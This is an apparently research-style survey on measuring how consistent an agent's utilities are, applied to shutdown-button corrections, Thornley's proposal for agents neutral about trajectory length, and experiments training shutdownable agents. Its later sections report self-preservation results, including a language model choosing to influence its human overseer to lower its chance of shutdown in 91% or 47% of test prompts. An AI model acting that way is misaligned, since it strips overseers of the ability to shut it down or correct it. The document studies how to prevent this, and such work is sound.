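Jerison and Jerison (1993), in *Approximately Rational Consumer Demand*, measure violations of the first two conditions and use the size of each violation to bound the distance from the consumer's demand function to functions that satisfy that condition exactly. Satisfying one condition is not enough for utility maximisation, but their earlier paper, *Approximately Rational Consumer Demand and Ville Cycles* (1992), relates asymmetry to the distance from the nearest demand function that a utility function could produce.

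Aguiar and Serrano (2014), in *Slutsky Matrix Norms and the Size of Bounded Rationality*, combine all three conditions. They find the smallest matrix E that repairs the Slutsky matrix when added to it, and show that its squared size splits into three parts:

‖E‖² = ‖E_symmetry‖² + ‖E_singularity‖² + ‖E_semidefiniteness‖².

For example, suppose the tea–coffee entry is 0.3 and the coffee–tea entry is 0.1. Changing both to 0.2 restores symmetry, and the size of that change is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. The published version, *Slutsky matrix norms* (Aguiar and Serrano, 2017), classifies the corresponding anomalies as inattention to changes in purchasing power, money illusion, and violations of the compensated law of demand.

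A small E means that the consumer's Slutsky matrix is close to a rational one. To show that the demand function is also close to a rational one, Aguiar and Serrano use a principle called "almost implies near". For any tolerance, a small enough E guarantees that some rational demand function lies within that tolerance of the consumer's. Aguiar and Serrano acknowledge that they have no explicit bound for how small E must be.

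De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, look at trade-offs instead. If tea costs twice as much as coffee, a consumer who maximises utility and buys both will value one more cup of tea as much as two more cups of coffee. Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution, or MRS. De Clippel and Rozen allow it to differ from the price ratio at each chosen bundle, provided that

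1 − ε ≤ MRS / (price ratio) ≤ 1 / (1 − ε).

If ε is 0.1 and the price ratio is 2, the MRS must lie between 1.8 and 2.22. The smallest ε that fits a consumer's purchases is never less than 1 minus Afriat's index, so small errors in trade-offs guarantee a high index, but not the reverse. In an experiment with 1,182 Dutch adults, the two measures ranked 15% of all pairs of people differently by rationality.

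These bounds concern purchases and rates of exchange between goods. Replacing a utility function with its square root changes neither, so even a bound of zero would leave θ undetermined.

### Distance from expected utility

In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) study choices among gambles, in which a person divides money between states of the world, only one of which will occur. They look for a single increasing, risk-averse utility function for money that fits every choice. If none exists, they let the person's beliefs vary from one choice to the next. Their distance e is the smallest number for which some such function fits when the person's odds for any two states never differ from the true odds by more than a factor of 1 + e. Perturbing prices or the utilities in each state, instead of beliefs, gives the same e.

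Echenique and colleagues applied this measure to three online experiments. Participants divided points between two accounts, each with a 50% chance of being the one paid out. Each participant did this 25 times at different exchange rates. Only five of the 3,724 participants made choices that fit expected utility exactly. The mean e for the others was 3.03 in one experiment and 2.49 in the other two. An e of 2.49 means that, under the best explanation of a person's choices, they treated one account as about 3.5 times as likely as the other in at least one choice, although the two were equally likely.

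Consistency with some utility function did not imply consistency with expected utility. e varied as much among participants with a perfect Afriat score as among participants in general. Some of those with a perfect score repeatedly put more points in the account where points were more expensive, which makes no sense when the accounts are equally likely. De Clippel and Rozen reanalysed one of the experiments and attributed most of the departure from expected utility to people who did not treat the accounts symmetrically.

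These distances may exaggerate how irrational people are, because e depends on a person's worst choice and on the budgets the experimenter offers. Echenique and colleagues also tested whether the results could have come from people who maximise expected utility but misread the prices. They rejected this explanation for at most 30% of participants in any experiment.

A distance of 2.49 is nevertheless far too large for an indifference correction. In the original example, continuing is an even gamble and θ is 0.25. If the odds are wrong by a factor of up to 3.49, the value of continuing could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.78, and θ anywhere from −0.03 to 0.53. To keep the error in V below 0.01, e would have to be below about 0.04. This calculation takes the utilities of the outcomes as given.

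### Preferences with a threshold

Some inconsistencies arise because an agent can't notice small differences. R. Duncan Luce illustrated this in 1956 with 401 cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the last. A person who tastes no difference between neighbouring cups will be indifferent between them, but may strongly prefer the first cup to the last. Their indifference is then not transitive, although an ordinary utility function requires it to be.

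Luce called such preferences a semiorder. With a finite set of options, a semiorder has a utility function u for which the agent prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + 1,

where the unit is the smallest difference that the agent notices. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that such a function exists if the agent never prefers an option to itself and its preferences satisfy two conditions:

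- If it prefers x to y and z to w, then it prefers x to w or z to y.
- If it prefers x to y and y to z, then for any option w it prefers x to w or w to z.

Paweł Dziewulski has used semiorders to give Afriat's index a psychological interpretation. A consumer who scores 0.95 may simply be unable to tell similar bundles apart. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) describes the same idea as "thick indifference curves".

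A semiorder puts both lower and upper bounds on utility differences. Suppose an agent prefers continuing to a long pause and the pause to shutdown. The difference between continuing and shutdown must then be more than two thresholds. If we can also get from continuing to shutdown in three steps that the agent does not notice, the difference is at most three thresholds, so θ lies between 2 and 3 in units of the threshold.

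Gambles can narrow the range. Suppose that, on a scale from a bad outcome at 0 to a good one at 1, shutdown is worth 0.25 and the threshold is 0.05. In a standard gamble, the agent prefers shutdown when the chance of the good outcome is below 20% and the gamble when it is above 30%. Between those values it is indifferent, and the midpoint gives the correct utility of 0.25. But the midpoint is correct only if the thresholds are equal in both directions. If the agent needs an advantage of 0.15 to give up a certain outcome but only 0.05 to give up a gamble, it is indifferent from 20% to 40%, and the midpoint overstates the utility of shutdown by 0.05.

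### Averaging measured differences

A more useful bound starts from measured utility differences. Suppose we measure each pair of n options separately, and let d(x, y) be how much better x is than y for the agent. The measurements might come from choice frequencies, or from the bonus that would make the agent indifferent between the two. Swapping the options changes only the sign, so d(y, x) = −d(x, y) and d(x, x) = 0.

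If the measurements match a utility function exactly, the differences around any loop of three options sum to zero:

d(x, y) + d(y, z) + d(z, x) = 0.

Exchange rates satisfy a similar condition when nobody can profit by trading dollars for euros, euros for yen, and yen for dollars. Suppose that the agent's preferences satisfy it only approximately, so that each loop sums to something between −ε and ε. We can then define the utility of x as its average advantage over all n options, including itself:

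u(x) = (1/n) Σ d(x, w),

where the sum runs over every option w. The error in the fitted difference between x and y is

u(x) − u(y) − d(x, y) = (1/n) Σ [d(x, w) − d(y, w) − d(x, y)]

= (1/n) Σ [d(x, w) + d(w, y) + d(y, x)].

Each term in the last line is the sum around a loop from x to w to y and back to x. The term is zero when w is x or y. The other n − 2 terms are at most ε in size, so

|u(x) − u(y) − d(x, y)| ≤ ε(n − 2)/n.

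For example, suppose we measure differences of 1 between x and y, 1 between y and z, and 1.7 between x and z. The loop sums to 1 + 1 − 1.7 = 0.3, so the error is at most 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. Averaging gives utilities of 0.9, 0 and −0.9 for x, y and z.

| Pair | Measured difference | Fitted difference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| y and z | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| x and z | 1.7 | 1.8 | +0.1 |

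This bound applies to utility differences, which are what a correction requires. The proof also shows that the error for continuing and shutdown depends only on loops that contain both of them. An observer who wants θ therefore needs only to compare continuing and shutdown with each other and with every other option, which takes 2n − 3 measurements. For 100 options, that is 197 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

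Averaging also reduces random error. If the agent is perfectly consistent but each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation s, the fitted difference has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). With 50 options, this is a fifth of the error in a single direct comparison.

No other method can guarantee a smaller maximum error than averaging for every set of measurements. Consider seven ranked options for which the measured difference between any two is 1, however far apart they are in the ranking. We would infer these differences from an agent that chooses the higher-ranked option in every pair 76% of the time, if the unit is the utility difference that produces that choice rate. Going down the ranking one step at a time gives a total difference of 6, but comparing the top and bottom directly gives 1. For any utility function, the absolute errors on these seven comparisons must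 add up to at least 5, so at least one error is 5/7 or more. Averaging produces no error larger than 5/7. For example, it puts the top and bottom 1.71 apart instead of 1.

Another utility function may fit a particular data set better than the one averaging produces. Suppose 100 options are equal in every comparison except that continuing beats shutdown by 0.3. Averaging reduces that difference to 0.006, an error of 0.294. If we instead assign 0.1 to continuing, −0.1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, no error exceeds 0.1. Linear programming can find the function with the smallest maximum error for any set of measurements.

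Which value to use for θ depends on why the direct comparison disagrees with the others. If the cause is measurement error, 0.006 is close to the truth. If the agent treats shutdown differently when the alternative is continuing, 0.3 describes the preference it will act on when it can influence the button. The theorem limits how far these values can differ, but it doesn't determine which is right. Any error in the scale of the measurements also affects that limit.

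### When some comparisons are missing

The average is also the utility function that minimises the sum of squared errors, provided we have compared every pair equally often. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, use least squares to extend it to incomplete data. Their method, known as HodgeRank, splits the measurements into three parts:

- differences that a utility function reproduces exactly
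- inconsistencies around loops of three options
- inconsistencies that appear only around longer loops.

Longer loops matter when comparisons are missing. Suppose we place six options in a ring, compare only neighbours, and find each option better than the next by 1. No three-way loop fails the test, because we haven't compared all three pairs in any group of three. But the differences around the full ring sum to 6 instead of 0, and the least-squares utility function makes all six options equal, with an error of 1 in every comparison. If we compare every pair, three-way loops are enough to test, because we can divide any longer loop into them.

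An observer who makes all 2n − 3 comparisons that involve continuing or shutdown avoids this problem for θ, even if every other comparison is missing. Each loop through the two options is then complete, so the averaging bound still applies.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the type of inconsistency shows which parts of a ranking to trust. If most of it comes from three-way loops, the order of closely ranked options may be unreliable while the order of distant ones is sound. In their example, people may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but almost all prefer the second group to the first. Continuing and shutdown may be similarly far apart, but this would make only the sign of θ reliable.

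### Sets of goods and gambles

An agent may value sets of things, such as the tasks it completes. Let f(A) be the value of set A, with f equal to 0 for the empty set. If the value of each item doesn't depend on what else is in the set, f is additive, and we can find the value of any set by adding up its items. Suppose f is only nearly additive, so that for any two sets A and B with no items in common,

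|f(A) + f(B) − f(A ∪ B)| ≤ Δ.

If we measure each item separately and add the results, the total for m items can be wrong by (m − 1)Δ, because each addition can introduce a new error of Δ. Nigel Kalton and James Roberts proved in 1983 that a better choice of item values keeps the error for every set below a fixed multiple of Δ, however many items there are. *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant* (Ho and Kania, 2026) proves that a multiple of about 18.71 is enough, down from the previously published 38.8. *Approximate modularity* (Gnacik, Guzik and Kania, 2020) shows that the multiple cannot be less than 3.

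For 1,000 items, the guaranteed limit on the error falls from 999Δ to 18.71Δ. For 19 items or fewer, simple addition has the better guarantee, but neither guarantee is very precise. If continuing and shutdown each lead to a large set of outcomes, the errors in V and S can add up to an error of 37.4Δ in θ. With Δ = 0.01, this could be 0.37, larger than the correction of 0.25 in the original example.

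A similar argument works for gambles. Let W(p) be the value that an agent places on a gamble p, measured on the standard-gamble scale. Under the independence axiom, the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts. Suppose this holds to within ε for every mixture:

|W(tp + (1 − t)q) − tW(p) − (1 − t)W(q)| ≤ ε.

For a gamble between two outcomes, the average of the outcome utilities then differs from W by at most ε. We can treat a gamble with four outcomes as a mixture of two gambles with two outcomes each, so its error is at most 2ε. Each further doubling of the number of outcomes adds at most ε, so a gamble with 1,024 outcomes has an error of at most 10ε. Donald Hyers and Stanisław Ulam proved a related theorem, that every nearly convex function is close to a convex one, with an error that depends on the number of dimensions. *A general theory of almost convex functions*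 generalises their theorem.

Ryan's agent with betweenness preferences, which valued continuing at 0.67 instead of 0.75, has an ε of at least 0.08. A designer can avoid this error by measuring the whole prospect of continuing, but must then repeat the measurement whenever the prospect changes.

### One reversed pair

The averaging bound uses the size of each inconsistency. If we know only which option the agent prefers in each pair, we can tell whether three options form a cycle, but not whether the cycle reflects a large conflict or a small one. Even if very few triples are cyclic, there may be no ranking that is nearly right about every pair that matters.

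Suppose an agent's preferences among 100 options follow a ranking, except that the agent prefers the bottom option to the top one. Each of the 98 options in the middle then forms a cyclic triple with those two, because the top option beats it, it beats the bottom option, and the bottom option beats the top. No other triples are cyclic.

| Measure of consistency | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs that the ranking predicts correctly | 4,949 of 4,950 (99.98%) |
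| Triples that are cyclic | 98 of 161,700 (0.06%) |
| Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency | 0.998 |
| Cyclic triples among those with both the top and bottom options | 98 of 98 |

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith calculated their coefficient by comparing the number of cyclic triples with the largest possible number, which is 41,650 for 100 options. An agent that chose at random would have a cycle in about a quarter of all triples.

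If the top option is continuing and the bottom one is shutdown, the best-fitting ranking gets the sign of θ wrong. It implies that the agent strongly prefers to continue, but the agent prefers to shut down when choosing between the two. A ranking that put shutdown above continuing would get at least 98 other pairs wrong, so any method that minimises the number of errors will choose the original ranking. With more options, this error remains but is harder to see, because the cyclic share for n options is 6/(n(n − 1)), which is about 0.0006% for 1,000 options and approaches zero as n grows.

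Measuring the sizes of the differences helps only if we look at individual loops. Suppose 100 options have utilities from 1 to 100, and every measured difference is correct except that the top option is measured as 99 worse than the bottom one instead of 99 better. The least-squares utility function still accounts for 99.5% of the variation in the measured differences and puts the top option 95 above the bottom. But each loop that contains both options has a sum of 198 in absolute value, twice the full range of utilities. The averaging bound then gives a maximum error of 194, which is exactly the error for this pair.

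An overall consistency score is therefore a poor test of whether a fitted utility function gives the right correction. The loops that contain both continuing and shutdown are a better test, and in this example all 98 of them fail.

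## What a split choice between two options shows

The loop test needs a direct comparison between continuing and shutdown. Suppose an agent makes that comparison many times and chooses each option about half the time. A Fechnerian model would give the two options equal utility, so θ would be zero and the agent would need no correction. But at least five kinds of agent would produce the same record:

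- Equal utilities with noise: the agent values both options equally, and random shocks settle each choice.
- A difference below the threshold: one option is slightly better, but the agent can't notice and picks arbitrarily.
- Opposed strong preferences: the agent draws a utility function for each choice, and half the draws strongly favour continuing while half strongly favour shutdown.
- Incomplete preferences: the agent finds neither option at least as good as the other.
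- Deliberate randomising: the agent would rather leave the matter to chance than settle on either option.

People may do several of these. The economists Agranov and Ortoleva report that repeated choices vary even when people get no feedback and so can't learn anything by experimenting. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) points out that once we allow for indecision, it is not obvious how choice data could distinguish it from indifference. This matters to a designer because the five agents would behave differently around a shutdown button.

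### Even splits between options that are not interchangeable

In 1960 Debreu objected to Luce's model with an example about musical recordings, which the economist Daniel McFadden later retold with buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The commuter also splits evenly when offered only the two buses, or only the car and the blue bus.

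All three pairs now have a frequency of 50%, so Luce's model gives the three options equal weights and predicts that the car's share will fall to a third when all three are available. But a commuter who doesn't care about colour treats the buses as interchangeable with each other but not with the car, so they will still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. A random utility model can reproduce this behaviour if the commuter strongly prefers the car on half of all days and strongly prefers either bus to the car on the rest.

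A designer could run the same test on an agent that splits evenly between continuing and shutdown by adding a second shutdown option that differs only in its label. If the total share of shutdown choices rises to two-thirds, the agent is spreading its choices evenly over the listed options. If the share stays at half, the agent is responding to what the options lead to.

In a standard random utility model, the commuter strictly prefers one bus in each draw, so a split choice does not show indifference. Suppose instead that x and y tied in 20% of draws and each was strictly better in 40%. Each would then be at least as good as the other in 60% of draws. Those shares add up to 120% because both include the ties, and the model would not determine which option the agent chooses in a tie. Economists could add a rule for breaking ties, but if the rule may vary from menu to menu, a model in which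 everything always ties would fit any data. They therefore require ties to have probability zero. Shocks with a continuous joint distribution guarantee this, because the difference between two shocks then has zero probability of exactly cancelling the difference in utility.

In such a model, every even split is a mixture of strict preferences. Each morning, the commuter slightly prefers one bus or the other. An even split could also come from strong preferences that favor different options on different draws. The two cases differ only in the size of the utility difference within each draw, which can't be inferred from the choice frequency for a single pair.

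### Improving one option slightly

Philosophers test for indifference by improving one option slightly, which they call sweetening. Let x be continuing, y be shutdown, and x⁺ be continuing with a bonus large enough that the agent chooses x⁺ over x almost every time. The test is how often the agent chooses x⁺ over y.

If x and y have equal utility, x⁺ exceeds both by the same amount. If the noise is also Fechnerian, an agent that chooses x⁺ over x 99% of the time must also choose x⁺ over y 99% of the time.

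An agent that only notices utility differences above a threshold may not change its choice when one option improves. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the utilities of x, y and x⁺, an improved version of x, are 0, 0.5 and 1.2. The agent notices that x⁺ is better than x, but not that it is better than y. A second noticeable improvement always makes the agent prefer the improved option to y, because that option is then more than two thresholds above x, while y is at most one threshold above x. This follows from the semiorder conditions.

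An even split that comes from strong, opposed preferences can persist under a larger bonus than one that comes from indifference. If half the draws favour x by 10 and half favour y by 10, adding a bonus to either option changes no choices until the bonus exceeds 10.

Incomplete preferences can also leave the split unchanged. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) gives the example of someone who chooses haphazardly between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also does so when the mint has chocolate chips, but always takes mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mint flavours, which have different utilities. A set of utility functions can represent them if the person prefers one flavour to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher.

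With such a set, the correction no longer has to equal one exact value. Suppose the set contains u₁ and u₂ from the random utility example, which required corrections of 0.25 and 0.75. For any correction between those values, u₁ ranks shutdown higher and u₂ ranks continuing higher, so the agent prefers neither.

Deliberate randomising can look the same. An agent might be torn between two utility functions, one that gives continuing 1 and shutdown 0, and another that reverses these values. Suppose it cautiously judges each plan by whichever function gives that plan the lower expected utility. Either option alone scores 0, but tossing a fair coin between them scores 0.5. If we add 0.2 to the utility of continuing under both functions, a fair coin toss is still the best plan, so the split stays at exactly 50%.

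Sweetening thus detects equal utilities with Fechnerian noise, but it often can't distinguish the other explanations from one another. Menus of three options can help. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, say that an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first over the second. They count the agent as indifferent between two options only if both compare in the same way with every third option, and otherwise attribute the split to indecision. If an indecisive agent prefers nothing else on the menu to an option, it should sometimes choose that option.

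The random utility agent that alternates between a ranking of three options and its reverse fails this test. It never chooses the middle option from all three, even though neither of the other two always beats it. A mixture in which the middle option sometimes ranks highest would pass. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that additive random utility models always pass if every combination of shocks is possible. They describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient conditions.

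### Whether a 60/40 split is a preference

In a Fechnerian model, a 60/40 split shows which option the agent prefers and how strongly. With logit noise, the strength of the preference is 0.41 times the noise scale. Under Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them stochastically, so a 60/40 split and a 99/1 split both count as a lack of preference.

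In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) defend this definition partly because they are interested in what agents do, and partly because it matches how we talk about people. If someone chooses X 60% of the time, they argue, we are inclined to think the person has no preference. On the view that the person does prefer X, they are deliberately taking the worse option the other 40% of the time.

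The argument is less convincing for lopsided splits. Ok and Tserenjigmid discuss someone who chooses x over y 99% of the time. Their formal test allows this person to be indifferent, but they find it more plausible that the person prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake or changes mood. In a logit model, every option has some chance of being chosen, so an agent with logit noise would have no preferences on Thornley's definition, even between $1 and $1 million.

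The Fechnerian reading uses more of the data, but if the agent's preferences vary, it wrongly treats how often they favour an option as a measure of how strongly they favour it. Thornley's definition avoids that inference. It is mainly meant to support a prediction about how the agent will act when it can influence its own shutdown.

### Preferences only between same-length trajectories

A trajectory is a possible life of an agent, a sequence of states and actions that ends when the agent shuts down. Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy two conditions:

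- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

For example, an agent might always prefer earning $5 to earning $3 if both trajectories last an hour, but choose stochastically between earning $3 in one hour and $5 in two. It would still choose stochastically if the $5 were raised to $5 million. If preferences are complete, any small improvement to one side of an exact tie creates a preference, so this agent's preferences are incomplete. Thornley's theorem about agents that interfere with their shutdown buttons assumes complete preferences, so the proposal avoids it.

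It might seem that such an agent would resist shutdown half the time. But outside a simple test environment, an agent rarely chooses a trajectory outright. It chooses between lotteries in which both early and late shutdown are possible, and resisting shutdown makes the late ones more likely. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, the agent ignores those probabilities. If X and Y can both lead to the same finite set of lengths, the agent always chooses X over Y when

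Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where the sums run over the possible lengths l, and u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that length. The agent acts as if it could not affect when it will be shut down.

This rule never subtracts S from V, so it needs no θ. It still needs a common scale for short and long trajectories, since tripling the utilities of the short ones would change how the agent trades off performance between the two. But a mistake in that scale would not give the agent a reason to change the chance of shutdown, because that chance doesn't appear in the rule.

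A familiar drawback of incomplete preferences is that someone might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with a worse flavour than they started with. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, but for a designer it is enough that an agent can do it.

### Paying to change the odds

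One further condition is that an agent that lacks a preference between X and Y must never accept less-preferred versions of them in order to shift probability between them. More exactly, suppose the agent prefers X to a variant X⁻ and Y to a variant Y⁻. It must then prefer any lottery between X and Y to any lottery between X⁻ and Y⁻, provided that both outcomes are possible in each lottery.

Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that violates this condition to a person who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. They expect training to discourage such self-defeating behaviour in advanced agents. But whether the behaviour is self-defeating depends on why the agent chose stochastically.

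Suppose the cautious agent that likes an even coin toss has a 10% chance of continuing and a 90% chance of shutdown if it doesn't interfere. It can make the chances equal by giving up 0.2 units of utility in either outcome. Doing nothing scores 0.1, because one of its utility functions values only continuing. Equalizing the chances scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The agent therefore always equalizes them, although on Thornley's definition it lacks a preference between continuing and shutdown. It is evening out odds that somebody else set, not biasing a coin that it chose to toss.

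An agent that draws one of the same two utility functions before each choice will pay half the time, because paying raises its expected utility from 0.1 to 0.3 under the function that values continuing and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3 under the other. An agent that prefers an option only when both functions rank it higher has no preference about paying, so it may pay too. Incomplete preferences of this common kind do not meet Thornley's condition.

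The next table gives each explanation's predictions for an even split. The last column assumes that the agent would always or almost always avoid the cost if paying it did not change the odds.

| Explanation | Continuing with a small bonus, against shutdown | Pays to turn a 10% chance of continuing into 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal utilities with Fechnerian noise | Chooses continuing almost always | Almost never |
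| Difference below the threshold | May still split, but not after two noticeable bonuses | Only if it can't notice the net loss |
| Opposed strong preferences | Still splits | Half the time |
| Incomplete preferences, set of utility functions | Still splits | Sometimes |
| Incomplete preferences that meet Thornley's condition | Still splits | Never |
| Deliberate randomising by the cautious agent | Still splits | Always |

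Thornley's condition also covers only costs that the agent always avoids, so it leaves out small costs when choices are noisy. A logit agent with a 60/40 split in favour of continuing gains 0.32 noise scales by raising its chance of continuing from 10% to 90%, so it benefits from accepting any smaller cost to do so. But in a direct comparison, it would avoid a cost of 0.32 noise scales only 58% of the time.

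### Training agents to choose stochastically

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to split their choices between trajectory lengths. The agents moved around small grids and collected coins of different values before a time limit. Pressing a button delayed the end, so each grid offered a short trajectory and a long one. Each agent attempted the same grid 32 times in a row without being able to remember its earlier attempts. On attempt i, its reward for collecting a coin of value c was

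λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier attempts with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of that length. Repeating a length raises a and so lowers the reward. Dividing by m makes the best short trajectory worth as much as the best long one. The agent can't alternate on purpose because it can't remember what it did, so the best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

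With λ = 0.9, as in the grid experiments, an agent that always collects the maximum earns 15.9 over 32 attempts if it never varies the length. An even split earns 32.7 on average, and a 60/40 split earns 32.2. Training therefore penalises a fixed choice heavily but barely rewards a move from 60/40 to 50/50.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with layouts they had not seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written versions of the task and tested it on 1,000 more. Each prompt offered five options, including taking a smaller coin without pressing the button and taking a larger coin after pressing it.

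Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's distribution over lengths,

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 for a fixed choice. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
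| A2C | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.96 |

In the detailed results, A2C's usefulness was 0.742, the same as PPO's. Agents trained with the ordinary reward, which equals the coin's value, had a neutrality of 0 in every case. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the grid agents from overfitting to the training grids, which made them more useful on new ones.

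Dividing by m requires an estimate of what the agent could achieve, which designers may not have for complex tasks. Thornley and colleagues had tested simpler agents without the division. One length offered a coin worth 1, and the value of the other length's coin varied. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when that coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A score of 0.5 corresponds to an 89/11 split, which still counts as a lack of preference under their definition.

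### What the neutrality score leaves open

Entropy depends only on the choice probabilities, so an even split scores 1 whichever of the five explanations is correct. Averaging the scores across grids loses more information. A mean of 0.75 could come from an agent that splits 79/21 on every grid, or from one that splits evenly on three-quarters of the grids and always chooses the same length on the rest. On Thornley's definition, only the first agent lacks a preference on every grid.

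In one set of 1,000 test prompts, the language model pressed the button and took the larger coin on 436 prompts, and took the smaller coin without pressing the button on the other 564. It never pressed the button and then took the smaller coin. The two coins differed by 1 to 25, so the model reliably responded to differences in value between trajectories of the same length. If it also had a single utility function with Fechnerian noise, those differences should have moved its probability of choosing each length far from 50% on many prompts. Its mean neutrality of 0.96 shows that this rarely happened.

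Equal utilities with ordinary noise are therefore a poor explanation. Comparisons between different lengths could still be noisier than comparisons within a length, as in a moderate utility model. The larger coin was never worth more than about 1.8 times the smaller one, so a much stronger sweetening test is possible. An experimenter could keep the short trajectory's coin at 30 and raise the long one's from 31 to 3,000. Under a moderate utility model with a fixed noise scale for that comparison, the agent should almost always press the button once the long trajectory's coin is valuable enough. If the agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, the split should not change.

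Thornley and colleagues argue that their training produces incomplete preferences. Their evidence is that agents choose a long trajectory with a coin worth 2 over a long one with a coin worth 1, but choose stochastically between either of these and a short trajectory with a coin worth 1. But they trained a separate agent for each grid, so no single agent showed the whole pattern. A proper test has to give the same agent all three choices.

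Even a stable split would not rule out strong preferences that oppose each other or deliberate randomising. The reward function might encourage randomising, since an even split earns twice as much as a fixed choice. To test for these explanations, an experimenter has to let the agent change the odds by giving up something it values.

Cullen and colleagues ran a related test with 100 prompts. In their example, the language model by default has a 90% chance of being shut down early with 21 coins and a 10% chance of being shut down late with 46. By influencing its human overseer, it could cut the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but it would then collect 8 coins if shut down early and 30 if shut down late. Influencing the overseer raises the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5, although the model gets fewer coins whether it is shut down early or late. An agent that ignored the probabilities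 would compare 21 + 46 = 67 with 8 + 30 = 38 and always leave the overseer alone.

The model trained with the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the one trained with the new reward did so 47% of the time. That is a large reduction, but Thornley's rule predicts 0%. With 100 prompts, 47% is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, so the model may have learned to split its choices whenever one option involves a later shutdown. Varying the number of coins the model forfeits by influencing the overseer would help to test this. A model that is choosing at random should still influence the overseer about half the time, even when doing so forfeits nearly all of its coins.

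## How consistent language models' measured preferences are

Most researchers who measure language models' preferences test released models that haven't had the special training Cullen and colleagues used. They find fairly stable rankings of outcomes, but their results provide much less evidence about the sizes of utility differences and almost none about shutdown.

### Forced choices and fitted utilities

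In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured 23 models' preferences over 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes and instructed the model to answer only "A" or "B", with no option for indifference. The researchers usually ran each prompt ten times, presented the outcomes in both orders, and averaged the answers.

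They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own mean utility μ and its own variance σ²:

ρ(x, y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

This is a moderate utility model rather than a Fechnerian one, because the noise scale differs from pair to pair and behaves like a distance. The sizes of the fitted gaps therefore depend on the assumption that each outcome contributes its own independent, normally distributed noise.

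*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a Fechnerian version, with the same variance for all 500 items on its list. The list contains 124,750 possible pairs, but the paper makes only 12,500 comparisons, so it never compares most pairs directly. If continuing and shutdown were one of those pairs, nobody could apply the loop test to them.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the triples that Mazeika and colleagues sampled formed cycles, compared with 25% for random choices. The fitted utilities also predicted unseen choices more accurately as models became more capable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used the same method on newer models, and accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 100% across models and subject areas.

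A prediction is correct if the model usually chooses the outcome with the higher fitted utility. Accuracy therefore tests only the ranking of outcomes, and that ranking does not determine θ.

Gambles can test the spacing of the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each gamble's fitted utility with the expected utility of its outcomes. The two would differ for an agent whose choice frequencies and attitudes to risk follow different scales, like the earlier agent with utilities 1, 2 and 4. The average difference was smaller for more capable models. The same was true for uncertain events whose probabilities the prompt did not give, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. For these events, the average difference had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

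This is encouraging for an indifference correction, which needs one scale for both purposes. But an average over many gambles does not rule out a large error on a particular one, such as a gamble between continuing and shutdown.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes (simple statistical models) to predict the utilities from a language model's internal activations. In larger models, the probes' utilities accounted for choices almost as well as utilities fitted to the choices themselves. However, a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use when it chooses, so a designer who reads V and S from the activations this way may not recover the quantities behind the model's choices.

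### How temperature changes the measurements

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a score for every possible token and then draws one at random, favouring those with higher scores. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly it favours them. If the answer is a single token, A or B, with scores z_A and z_B, then

ρ(A, B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_A − z_B)/T)).

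Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this is the logit model, with the scores as utilities and the temperature as the noise scale. The formula holds for any single prompt even if the model's preferences are incoherent, because coherence depends on whether the scores from different prompts are consistent with each other.

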